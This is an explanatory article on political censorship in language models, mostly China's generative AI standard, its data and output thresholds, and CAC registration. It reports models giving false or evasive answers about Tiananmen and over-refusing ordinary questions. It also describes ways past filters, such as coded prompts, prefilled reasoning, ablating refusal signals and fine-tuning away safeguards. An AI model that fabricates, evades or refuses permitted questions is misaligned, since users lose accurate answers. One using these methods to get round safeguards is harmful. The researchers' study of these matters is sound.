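# Political screening of AI training data and outputs: how it is done, what it does to models, and how countries' rules compare

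## What political screening is and where it acts in an AI system

Political screening means checking the text an AI model learns from, or the answers it gives, for political or ideological content that a rule forbids or disfavours, and then removing or changing that content. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. China has the most detailed screening system, and its national standard for generative AI services sets numerical tests for both training data and answers. The United States, the European Union, Russia, India and Turkey also have rules that affect what a model may say about politics, though they work in quite different ways.

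### How developers make and serve a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict the next piece of text from the text so far. Developers build a model in stages. They first collect text, much of it from the internet, and clean it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes teams building elaborate filters at this stage to cut harmful content, duplicates and private information. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns from this huge body of text by predicting what comes next. In post-training, developers show the model example answers and reward some kinds of reply over others until it behaves like an assistant.

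A company can offer its finished model as a hosted service, which means it runs the model on its own computers and lets people reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface. It can also make the model open-weight by publishing the files so that anyone can download and run them. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, do both. In a hosted service, the user's message passes through the company's software before it reaches the model, and the reply passes through it before it reaches the user.

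Screening can act at five points: the selection and filtering of pre-training data, post-training, hidden instructions to the model, a check on the user's question, and a check on the answer.

### One question at five points

A plain answer to the question "What happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989?" would be that Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, and by some estimates thousands, while clearing pro-democracy protesters from Tiananmen Square and the streets around it. An AI system that screens this topic gives a different response, which depends on where the screening acts.

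If a developer removed text about the June 1989 killings in Beijing from the pre-training data, the model would answer questions about them with a vague paragraph about the city in the late 1980s or a wrong guess. The clearest evidence that such a gap can last comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. They used a keyword list to find suspect documents, and in one version a classification model (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) made the final decision on part of the data. The filtered models lacked the targeted knowledge and did no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the missing subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on it. But they could use the facts when someone supplied them in the prompt,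 so a model trained without text about the killings could answer correctly if a web search gave it an article about them.

Politics is probably harder to filter than virology, because people mention political events in every kind of writing. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, consider it effectively impossible to exclude all objectionable content at this scale. Training data can also have gaps even if the developer filters nothing. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, point out that decades of online censorship have left some subjects, such as protests, largely absent from the Chinese-language text available for training.

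In post-training, by contrast, the history stays in the data and the developer trains the model to withhold it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, responded to a request to explain the significance of 4 June 1989 with "I cannot provide information on this topic" and offered to help with other questions about history, culture or technology. Post-training can also lead a model to give an official account, stating as settled fact that the government acted firmly to restore order.

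Researchers can distinguish this kind of withholding from ignorance by questioning a model repeatedly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, but occasionally gave correct ones. A model that had never learned the facts would be very unlikely to answer correctly.

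The third point is the hidden instruction, or system prompt, which is text that the operator of a service places before every conversation. The model processes this text, but the user does not see it. An operator could write "treat questions about 1989 as outside your scope" or "follow the government's published position on Chinese history". The user would then get a polite refusal or an official account and could not tell which stage had produced it. Casademunt and colleagues tried the reverse, instructing Qwen3 to be completely honest and withhold nothing. Other methods drew out the truth more reliably, which suggests that an instruction cannot easily undo the effects of post-training.

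Behavior learned in training can look like an operator's hidden instruction. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3's reasoning, the working text that some models write before they answer. The researchers asked about China's international reputation and forced the reasoning to open with a sentence about remembering its training on what to say about China. Qwen3 then wrote a list of rules, which included keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. The list reads like a hidden instruction, but no operator had supplied one. The list alone is weak evidence, since the forced sentence presupposes that such rules exist. Stronger evidence comes from the comparison with other countries. When the researchers replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the rules called for neutrality.

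The last two points are outside the model. A hosted service can check the question against a keyword library (a list of words and phrases that mark forbidden content) or pass it to a classification model, and block it at that stage. The user then sees an error message or a stock apology. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and decrypted the traffic between browser and server to see where each block occurred. Four of the five (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao) blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at the question stage in both forms of Chinese. They also blocked a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June. Qwen's servers rejected such questions with an explicit error. DeepSeek showed no on-screen warning, so a user could not have told the block from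 a refusal the model had learned.

A filter that checks the model's answer may remove text the user has already started reading, because services display a reply word by word as the model generates it. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes DeepSeek users who hinted at the "Tank Man" photograph, taken during the 1989 crackdown, by mentioning the tanks and the man's shopping but not the event. Text about the photograph appeared and was then replaced by "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." Answers were still disappearing in late 2026. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) recounts a test in which researchers asked nine models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China, and twice saw text appear and then disappear.

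Services block questions more consistently than they block answers. Ablove and colleagues ran every question five times and found that the services that block at the question stage nearly always did so in every run. Of the 349 questions whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked all five times, because the model words its reply differently each time and does not always trigger the filter. Three of the services also had a filter between these two stages, which stopped the exchange after a web search returned results but before the model wrote anything.

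### What travels with a downloaded model

The effects of data filtering and post-training are in the weights, so every copy carries them. The developer can also include hidden instructions in the published files as a default, though whoever runs the model can read and delete them. The checks on questions and answers are separate programs on the company's servers. Someone who downloads the model does not normally get them, and another company that hosts the same weights may add its own filters or none. The official app can therefore start to answer the 4 June question and then remove the answer, while the same model on a private computer responds differently. Researchers used this difference to separate the effects of the DeepSeek app's filters from those of the R1 model's training.

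This matters because many people build on these files. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen has been downloaded over 3 billion times and that its American users include Airbnb and Uber. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers working from Chinese models struggled to remove the guidance embedded in them.

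Some kinds of screening seem harder to remove from a model than others. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can undo existing safeguards in open-weight models, while the models they trained on filtered data withstood far more. Plain refusals look easiest to remove. Casademunt and colleagues expected that erasing the internal signal associated with refusing would eliminate most of them. False answers were harder to remove. Several techniques, such as having the model continue a plain text instead of replying in a chat, made answers more truthful, but none eliminated all the falsehoods.

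### Refusal, omission, official framing and fabrication

Studies of screened models measure four outcomes, and one answer can show several of them at once.

Refusals, or replies that decline to answer, are the easiest outcome to count. Pan and Xu searched short replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", and their count agreed with human judgement more than 90 percent of the time. But a test that looks only for refusals would count many evasive replies as compliant. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models, when asked political questions in Chinese, often redirected the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified help.

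Omission means leaving out a central fact. An answer to the 4 June question might accurately say that students gathered in the spring of 1989 to demand reform and that the protests ended in June, but not mention that the army killed protesters. Pan and Xu report that one Chinese model, when asked about internet censorship in China, never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. To measure omission, researchers need something to compare the answer with. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared models with each other, and counted an omission when one model left out a crime that most of the others accused the same politician of. This method misses any fact that most models leave out.

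Official framing presents a government's position as fact instead of giving an independent account. The model that left out the Great Firewall also produced this kind of framing, in a line saying that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Fabrication means that the answer contains an outright falsehood. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, its answer described a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

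Models also invent things when they have learned too little about a subject, so a single false answer does not prove screening. To account for this, Casademunt and colleagues assembled more than 1,500 facts for 90 questions on censored subjects, generated ten answers to each question, and recorded whether each answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact.

### Screening for viewpoint and ordinary moderation

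All large AI companies block some material. When they block images of child abuse or help with fraud, they do so because it injures victims, whatever the politics of the person asking. Viewpoint screening blocks content because of the position it takes, for example by allowing praise of a government but not criticism of it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that scholars often treat censorship as a subset of moderation, and considers whether suppressed content is harmful or whether leaving it out serves an institution's interests.

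To test for the difference, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the politics from a prompt and checking whether the model refuses less often. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with covert propaganda, compared how often 19 models complied with harmless political claims and with claims critical of China. For ten models, the rate fell by less than 10 points on the China-critical claims. For Kimi K3 it fell by 64, but part of that drop came from its provider, Moonshot, which rejected 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts with a filter error before returning any answer. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical claims (83 percent) than with the harmless ones (70 percent), which looks like general caution about politics.

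The two kinds of content are harder to separate when a single rule covers both. A 2024 draft of China's standard, which Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, lists 31 risks, including both "undermining national unity and social stability" and discrimination. Developers would have to use one keyword library for both. Rules elsewhere against extremism, incitement or false news raise a similar difficulty, because each covers some real harm but someone has to decide how broadly to apply it.

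### Who decides what to block

In China, companies usually decide what to block. Under this arrangement, called delegated enforcement, the state sets the duty and punishes failure. Chinese internet platforms have operated this way for years. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* describes software that checks every post against keyword lists, then deletes it or passes it to a human reviewer. One platform treated the term "concentration camp" as sensitive only in combination with "Xinjiang", the region where China has detained Uyghurs on a mass scale. Pan and Xu see the same arrangement in the rules for AI. China's Interim Measures of 2023 tell providers what their services must not generate. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, supervises the providers and can fine them or shut them down.

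Firms under the same law block very different amounts. Of the 240 versions of their questions that Ablove and colleagues tried, Baidu's service blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These figures cover only the filters outside the model, so Doubao is not necessarily the most open of the five. A model already trained to give safe answers leaves less for a filter to block. A firm that faces punishment for what it lets through, but little for what it blocks by mistake, has reason to block too much. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

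Governments say these duties protect the public. Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids content that incites separatism or undermines "national unity and social stability", and the Measures also require providers to make answers more accurate and reliable. Few people object to accuracy, and a chatbot that spreads a false rumour during a riot can do damage.

The free-expression objection is that the authority defining stability and falsehood is often the subject of the question. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Qwen, and its *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes current Chinese models as instruments "for tight control over information". Pan and Xu add that users may not notice this control. A deleted post or blocked website is visibly missing, but a chatbot nearly always replies, even if only with an apology or a wrong answer. The concern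 extends beyond Chinese products. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study which found that major AI models are likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world.

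## China's national standard for generative AI services

Chinese companies screen their chat services because of a legal duty in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued on 10 July 2023. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop models without offering them to that public are exempt.

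Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve virtues that the Communist Party promotes, such as prosperity and friendship. It bans services from producing certain content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, anything that harms the nation's image, and "fake and harmful information". It also forbids discrimination, unfair competition and invasions of privacy. Article 9 treats the provider as the producer of whatever its model generates, which leaves a company little room to blame the user who asked for it. Under Article 14, a company that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities.

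Article 17 also requires providers of any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. The Measures do not define that phrase, but it very likely covers a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people. Penalties under Article 21 range from warnings to suspension of the service, with prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime.

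These articles give no numerical limits on how much forbidden text a training corpus may hold or how many bad answers a model may give before it fails. China's standards bodies set those limits over the next two years.

### From technical document to national standard

TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published the first final set of figures on 29 February 2024. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) required providers to assess themselves clause by clause and submit the report when they registered a service. For in-house assessments, the company's legal representative and the managers of the safety assessment and legal review all had to sign. A company that missed a requirement could admit it and either prove that another measure had the same effect or submit a plan to meet the requirement.

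*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) turned this document into a national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it has been in force since 1 November 2025. Its title is also translated as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

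Two companion standards with the same dates go into more detail. SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), or GB/T 45652, covers training data. SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), or GB/T 45674, covers the example answers that people write or rank for post-training. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, no full text of either had appeared publicly by 19 December 2025, seven weeks after they took effect.

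The 2025 standard keeps nearly all the thresholds of TC260-003 but drops several clauses. One barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. Read broadly, that clause would have excluded even harmless pages on a blocked website, whereas the 2025 standard's test for a source is how much forbidden content it contains. The new standard also drops a requirement to build only on registered foundation models and a warning about AI that might deceive people or copy itself. Its additions include rules for models that run on a phone or other device. Providers must include a keyword library to check the model's answers and update the library regularly when the device is online.

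The standard's preface lists 41 drafting organisations, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, as well as universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Alibaba and Baidu, but not DeepSeek, had also helped to draft TC260-003. Companies that have to pass the tests therefore helped to write them, though the preface does not identify who proposed which figure.

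The T in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. Bit Wise explains that such a standard is not legally binding but may become so in practice, and the introduction to GB/T 45654 shows how, since it lists support for registration, testing and evaluation among the document's purposes. A company breaks no law merely by missing a threshold. It does have to get through the security assessment that Article 17 demands, and the standard is the most detailed public account of what a satisfactory one contains. (The regulator also runs tests of its own.)

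Some of the standard's thresholds have less formal authority than others. The 5% limit on forbidden content in a data source and the 90% pass mark for a model's answers are in the main text. Most of the other thresholds are in Appendix B, which is labeled "for reference", though TC260-003 had them in its main requirements. The companion standard on training data puts the pass marks for data samples back into its main text.

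### The 31 risks

Everything the standard measures depends on a list in Appendix A, which sorts 31 risks into five groups:

- A.1, eight risks: content that violates the core socialist values.
- A.2, nine risks: discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region, sex or health.
- A.3, five risks: commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets.
- A.4, seven risks: violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
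- A.5, two risks: inaccurate or useless answers in services with high safety needs, such as medical advice.

Group A.1 covers political risks and some others. It lists incitement to "subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system", "harming the national image" and "undermining national unity", followed by terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, false information and anything else that Chinese law prohibits. Each risk gets a single line, without a definition or an example. A company therefore has to decide for itself whether a factual account of the famine of 1959–61 harms the national image. It then has to report, to the percentage point, how often its data and answers contain harm of that kind.

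### Choosing and filtering the training data

Before collecting any data, the developer takes a random sample from each proposed source, which can be a website's domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. If more than 5% of the content falls under any of the 29 risks in groups A.1 to A.4, the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples each source again and must not train on any that exceeds 5%. SAMR sets no sample size for either check. An assessor later reads at least a tenth of the developer's records to check whether the developer excluded the sources that failed.

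Because the rule applies to whole sources, it can remove a great deal of harmless text. If a news site has 10,000 articles and 600 contain forbidden content, the rate is 6%, and the developer can't use the other 9,400 either. If an open dataset has 10 million documents and 400,000 are forbidden, the rate is 4%, and the developer may collect and clean it. The standard names no outlets, but the rule implies that foreign outlets that report often on Chinese politics would probably fail, which would also exclude their sports coverage.

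SAMR's training-data standard requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, and it counts all text in one language as a type. Taken literally, this allows no more than 100 sources for all the Chinese text used to train a model. Developers presumably get around the limit by counting a large web collection as one source. Doing so would also weaken the 5% rule, because one objectionable site barely changes the percentage of objectionable content in a huge collection.

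Developers may use foreign text, but they must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic text in the same training batch. Neither standard gives a ratio. "Foreign" means from outside mainland China, so it includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

The developer must then filter all remaining data, using keywords, classification models, manual checks or other methods. For text, the training-data standard calls for a keyword library, a second list for ambiguous terms, and a classification model. It also requires separate tools for each language, so a developer cannot simply translate its Chinese word list to filter English text. An assessor draws at least 1,000 filtered items and expects to find no forbidden content, except in items the developer has recorded and kept out of training. The earlier draft, SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training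 and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), set the sample at 100.

The final step is a test of the whole corpus. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must contain none of the listed risks. Keyword tools or classification models then check at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be free of those risks. GB/T 45654 requires separate samples for each kind of data, so text and images each need their own 4,000 items for the human check.

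### What the data test can and cannot detect

A pass mark of 96% allows 160 failures in a sample of 4,000 items. If 4% of the corpus is forbidden content, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000), or about 0.6 percentage points either way. A corpus with a true rate of 3.5% would pass about 96 times in 100, and one with a rate of 5% would almost never pass. These odds are almost the same for a million documents as for a trillion, because the error depends on sample size and hardly at all on corpus size.

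The standard still allows a large amount of forbidden content to remain. In a corpus of a billion documents, a 2% failure rate leaves 20 million documents with forbidden content, and a 4% rate leaves 40 million. The standard does not set the length of an item, so a "document" here could be a sentence or a book.

A sample of this size also reveals almost nothing about any single subject. Suppose one document in 100,000 describes the killings of June 1989. A billion-document corpus would hold 10,000 such documents, and a sample of 4,000 would miss all of them about 96% of the time. The test can show that a corpus is fairly clean overall, but whether documents about a particular event remain depends on the filters and on whether someone put the right words in the keyword library.

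SAMR describes classification models as tools both for filtering training data and for assessing content. A developer that uses the same model for both is almost certain to get a high score on the automated check, because any text the model missed when filtering will also pass the check. That may be why the automated pass mark is two points higher than the manual one, though the standard gives no reason.

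Bit Wise reports that Chinese industry analysts call the theory behind this approach "safe in, safe out", meaning that a model that never learns unwanted content should not produce it. Alibaba objected in an April 2024 article, which argued for a more open attitude to training data outside a few red lines, such as national security, and for placing more of the restrictions on outputs. The biological weapons experiments by O'Brien and colleagues partly support the theory, but they aimed to remove one narrow subject as completely as possible, whereas the Chinese test allows millions of unwanted items to remain across 31 risks. Qwen3 occasionally answers questions about Tiananmen correctly, as one would expect if facts survive this kind of filtering and later training suppresses them.

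### Writing the example answers

The rules are stricter for post-training data, where each example has more influence on how the model replies. After filtering, fine-tuning data should contain no known risk content. An assessor checks at least 1,000 items, or a tenth of the data, and the data fails if even one item contains such content.

Much of this data comes from annotators, the people who write model answers or rank alternative ones. Article 8 of the Interim Measures already required clear annotation rules, training for annotators and spot checks. GB/T 45654 adds an exam that annotators must pass before they start, and bars anyone from both writing and reviewing items in the same task. It also separates functional annotation, which teaches the model to do useful work, from safety annotation, which teaches it to respond safely to the listed risks. Reviewers sample each batch of functional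 data, send inaccurate batches back and discard any batch in which they find forbidden content. For safety data, a reviewer must approve every item.

SAMR's annotation standard recommends at least 200 safety items for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total, including 1,600 for the political group. Safety items should make up at least 3% of all annotations, down from 30% in the draft that Bit Wise examined. If more than 5% of the safety items fail review, the organiser must discard the batch.

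Under the same standard, annotators should answer a prompt that touches on a listed risk with a reply that avoids the risk and offers "positive guidance". In one example, a user asks how to download pirated software. The approved answer declines, cites China's copyright law and suggests free legal alternatives, while the rejected answer gives download links. Reinforcement learning uses such pairs to make replies like the rejected one less likely. In another example, the model explains why a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.

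None of the worked examples concerns politics. A reply to a political question that followed the same method would reject the premise and steer the user towards an approved account. Such a reply would resemble the official framing that researchers have found in Chinese models.

### Testing the model's answers

For the finished model, the developer builds a keyword library and several banks of test questions. The library must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated at least once a week. The main question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, cover every risk and every language the service supports, and be updated monthly. The minimums for the individual risks add up as follows.

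| Risk group | Risks | Keywords | Output-test questions | Questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Core socialist values | 8 | 1,600 | 400 | 160 |
| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | 900 | 450 | 180 |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | none | 100 | none |
| A.4 Rights of others | 7 | none | 140 | none |
| A.5 Sensitive services | 2 | none | 40 | none |
| Sum of the minimums | 31 | 2,500 | 1,130 | 340 |
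| Required size | | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

The standard requires 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each discrimination risk. These make up 2,500 of the 10,000 entries, and the company chooses the other 7,500. It could spread them evenly or use them all for the names of dissidents and coded references to banned events, so two libraries that both meet the standard may have little in common. The standard requires no keywords for copyright, privacy or medical accuracy.

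The weekly keyword update also lets companies respond to new events far faster than they could by retraining a model. If a scandal breaks on Monday, a company can add the names involved by Tuesday. SAMR requires providers to screen what users type, by keywords, classification models or similar means, and to employ staff who keep up with national policy. Providers must also suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden content. TC260-003 had set the limit at three such entries in a row or five in a day. Under the 2025 text, each provider sets its own limit and publishes it.

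In the output test, people judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn from the main bank, and software judges the answers to at least 1,000. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must pass, counting all the risks together. If a developer builds the smallest permitted bank, 400 of its 2,000 questions concern the political risks in group A.1, and a sample of 1,000 would include about 200 of them. A model could give forbidden answers to 100 of those 200 and still pass, provided it made no other mistakes. The standard also sets no minimum number of questions for each language, so a developer could write nearly all of them in Chinese and only a few in English.

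The test questions are plain and, as Bit Wise points out, not designed to trick the model. GB/T 45654 does suggest using a separate bank of questions that can draw out risky replies, as one option during training.

A note in the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The 90% pass mark applies to that output, so an app can't raise its score by deleting bad answers after they appear. This probably encourages developers to build restrictions into the model itself, though the standard doesn't state that as an aim. Developers can raise the score with cleaner data or more safety training, and perhaps with a hidden instruction, since that also changes the direct output. Restrictions added in training also affect anyone abroad who downloads the model, even though the Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China.

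### The duty to refuse and the duty to answer

A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on the output test. To close this loophole, the standard requires models to answer all questions except those that are "obviously extreme" or obviously try to draw out forbidden content, which they must refuse.

The standard requires two banks of at least 500 test questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The first covers the 17 political and discrimination risks. The second covers China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and "heroic martyrs" (people the state honours for dying in its service), as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Each risk or subject must have at least 20 questions. An assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model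 must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and at most 5% of those from the second, so a sample of 300 allows up to 15 mistakes per bank.

With so few questions, luck affects the result more than in the data test. If the question bank is large, a model that wrongly refuses 7% of permitted questions would still pass about one time in ten.

The limit on over-refusal helps users because it gives a company a reason to let its model discuss the Cultural Revolution or ethnic policy, when blocking the whole subject would be easier. A model built for one field gets an exception, so the maker of a medical assistant can leave Chinese history out of the questions the model is expected to answer and have it refuse questions on that subject instead.

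For a general chatbot, the two duties conflict on contested subjects. The question "Why do some people criticise one-party rule in China?" concerns China's system, so a refusal may count as an error. A frank answer that mentioned political prisoners and censorship might count as harming the national image. An answer that set out the official case for Party leadership and briefly noted that some people disagree would satisfy both duties. The standard does not order developers to train models this way, and a neutral encyclopaedia-style reply might also pass. But together the tests favour official framing over refusals and frank answers. TC260 stated this goal more openly in 2024, when it required providers to check users' input in every conversation to guide the model towards "positive" content.

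Companies have some freedom in how they handle the conflict, because they write the questions themselves. The standard includes no sample questions, so one developer can put a question about Mao's responsibility for the famine in the bank of questions its model should refuse, while another can put it in the bank its model should answer. A developer worried that its model refuses too often can fill the bank of questions to answer with easy ones about rivers and festivals. The standard also doesn't define a refusal, so an assessor could accept an evasive paragraph as an answer and pass the model.

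The rules on accuracy do little to settle such cases. The standard requires developers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Mainstream perception agrees with the evidence on matters such as the boiling point of water, but it may simply be the official account on events that Chinese media have not been free to report for decades. A developer who trained a model to contradict that account could not easily cite this clause in defence.

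## Registration, official testing and enforcement in China

A Chinese company must register a chatbot with the CAC before launching it. The company's own test scores are not enough, because officials also test the model before they accept the registration. Bit Wise reconstructed this process in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, using official documents and interviews conducted between April and June 2024 with lawyers who had guided AI companies through it. The lawyers described procedures that were poorly formalised and kept changing, and they contradicted one another on some points, so practice probably varies by province and has changed since.

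### From finished model to application

A company in China that has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as an app normally starts by registering its algorithm. China introduced this requirement in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a feed. The company gives its name, the kind of service and the type of algorithm, and attaches a self-assessment. The 2022 rules let companies file up to ten working days after launch, and registration is still largely a formality.

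The authorities then ask for a second, much harder registration, which Chinese lawyers call "large model registration." The CAC does not use that term, and the Interim Measures mention only a security assessment and the older filing. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

For this second registration, the company submits its self-assessment report, service agreement, rules for annotators, list of blocked keywords and test questions. The keywords and questions matter most for political screening because, under the standard, the company chooses nearly all of them. Officials can see from them which people and events the company included and which it missed.

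The company also produces the test results in the report. It may hire an outside agency to run the tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially no company does.

A firm that builds an app on someone else's registered model only has to register with the local cyberspace office, since the model's developer has already gone through the full process.

### Tests by the authorities

The Hangzhou company next creates test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office so officials can question the model before its public release. If they are unhappy with the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and the officials test it again until they are satisfied. Some lawyers said the CAC had handed this work to outside agencies. Others disagreed about whether provincial offices run tests at all or only forward the documents to Beijing.

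The authorities publish neither their test questions nor a pass mark, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to take priority. A company that does not know the questions has reason to block more than the standard requires. It is also unclear whether officials check for over-refusal. If they don't, the standard's limit on refusing permitted questions is much weaker in practice.

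Scholars disagree about whether this process amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who says lawyers have observed that many firms now only file their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made registration work like a licence. For public chatbots, the evidence from the lawyers supports Sheehan's account, because officials get access before launch and can keep the service offline. Zhang's description fits the older algorithm registration better.

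After launch, the company and the regulator seem to stay in contact, much as Chinese social media platforms do with the officials who oversee them. The standard also requires a company to repeat the whole security assessment after "important" updates, but doesn't define "important". Replacing the underlying model presumably qualifies, while adding a new subject to the keyword library presumably does not. Most of the changes developers make fall between these two, such as another round of post-training that changes how a model discusses history.

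The register offers limited evidence of how often updates lead to a new filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice covering registrations in September and October 2026, lists 133 new services and only one whose registered details had changed. Chinese companies release new versions far more often than that. They may register some upgrades as new services or repeat the assessment without changing the public record, but many updates may never go through a second assessment.

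### How many services have registered

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed registration with the CAC, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions that run on those services' models. Cui (2025), citing the agency's report, gives 64 services for December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total therefore grew by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 added in all of 2025.

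These figures cover only successful registrations, because the CAC does not publish rejections. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. Some may keep doing this for a long time. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had registered. The rest were not necessarily held up in the registration process. Research institutions had built 60 of them and may never have planned a public launch.

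Registration delays were a problem in 2024. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering a lighter process for less risky models. That August the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline registration and reduce companies' compliance costs. Registrations have grown faster since then, which could equally reflect a quicker process or more applicants.

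Bit Wise gives no typical waiting time, staff number or cost, but the standard allows a rough estimate of the minimum labour. At a minute per item, one person would need about 67 hours to read the 4,000 training items and 17 hours to judge 1,000 answers. Writing 6,200 safety examples at ten minutes each would take about 1,030 hours, or six months of full-time work. A large company can easily do this much work. It also needs people to monitor the service after launch, and according to Bit Wise, the big firms probably have whole teams for this.

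For a small company, waiting for approval may cost more than the work needed to get it. Bit Wise suggests that some firms will respond by selling to businesses, where the requirements are lighter, or by launching abroad while they wait for approval at home. But industry insiders say officials sometimes demand registration for products sold to businesses too.

### Stricter on answers, easier to cheat on data

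Provincial offices often expect higher scores than the standard requires, according to Bit Wise, which bases this on advice from NetEase, a technology company that helps others comply with the content rules. NetEase recommends a bank of at least 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, while the standard requires 2,000. It also advises clients to show that their model refuses at least 97% of the questions it should refuse, instead of 95%. In a sample of 300 questions, the higher rate cuts the permitted mistakes from 15 to nine. NetEase sells compliance services, so it benefits when the task looks difficult, but its advice is consistent with what the lawyers said about repeated rounds of official testing.

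Training data is easier to hide than a model's answers. L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, argues that a company can train on forbidden data and conceal it from the regulator. Several lawyers also said that the rules on documenting where data came from are hard to enforce. These are opinions, not proven cases of fraud, but the way officials test makes them plausible. A test account lets officials ask the model about 1989 and read the answer, but it reveals almost nothing about which documents the developer used, so they would have to rely on the developer's own records.

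Companies therefore face closer checks on a model's outputs than on its training data. Alibaba had asked for roughly this approach in its April 2024 article. It wanted limits on outputs and compensation for harm, with lighter control of data unless the data involved national security, personal information or companies' trade secrets. Alibaba had given part of the reasoning two months earlier, in a white paper that attributed much of the risk to malicious questions from users. If a user can get a bad answer from a model trained on clean data, filtering the data further gives little extra protection.

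The final rules mostly did not follow this argument. They kept the limits on forbidden content in each source and in the whole corpus, and the pass marks cover political, discriminatory and commercial risks well beyond Alibaba's three red lines. CSET's translators note that the final version of SAMR's standard has much more detail than the draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. CSET points out that the draft companion standard on training data also covers criticism of Communist Party rule. Alibaba got some relief, since the final text dropped the ban on training with information blocked in China and moved many thresholds into an appendix "for reference". CSET's translators doubt that companies will follow the stricter measures closely, because competition is fierce and companies release models quickly.

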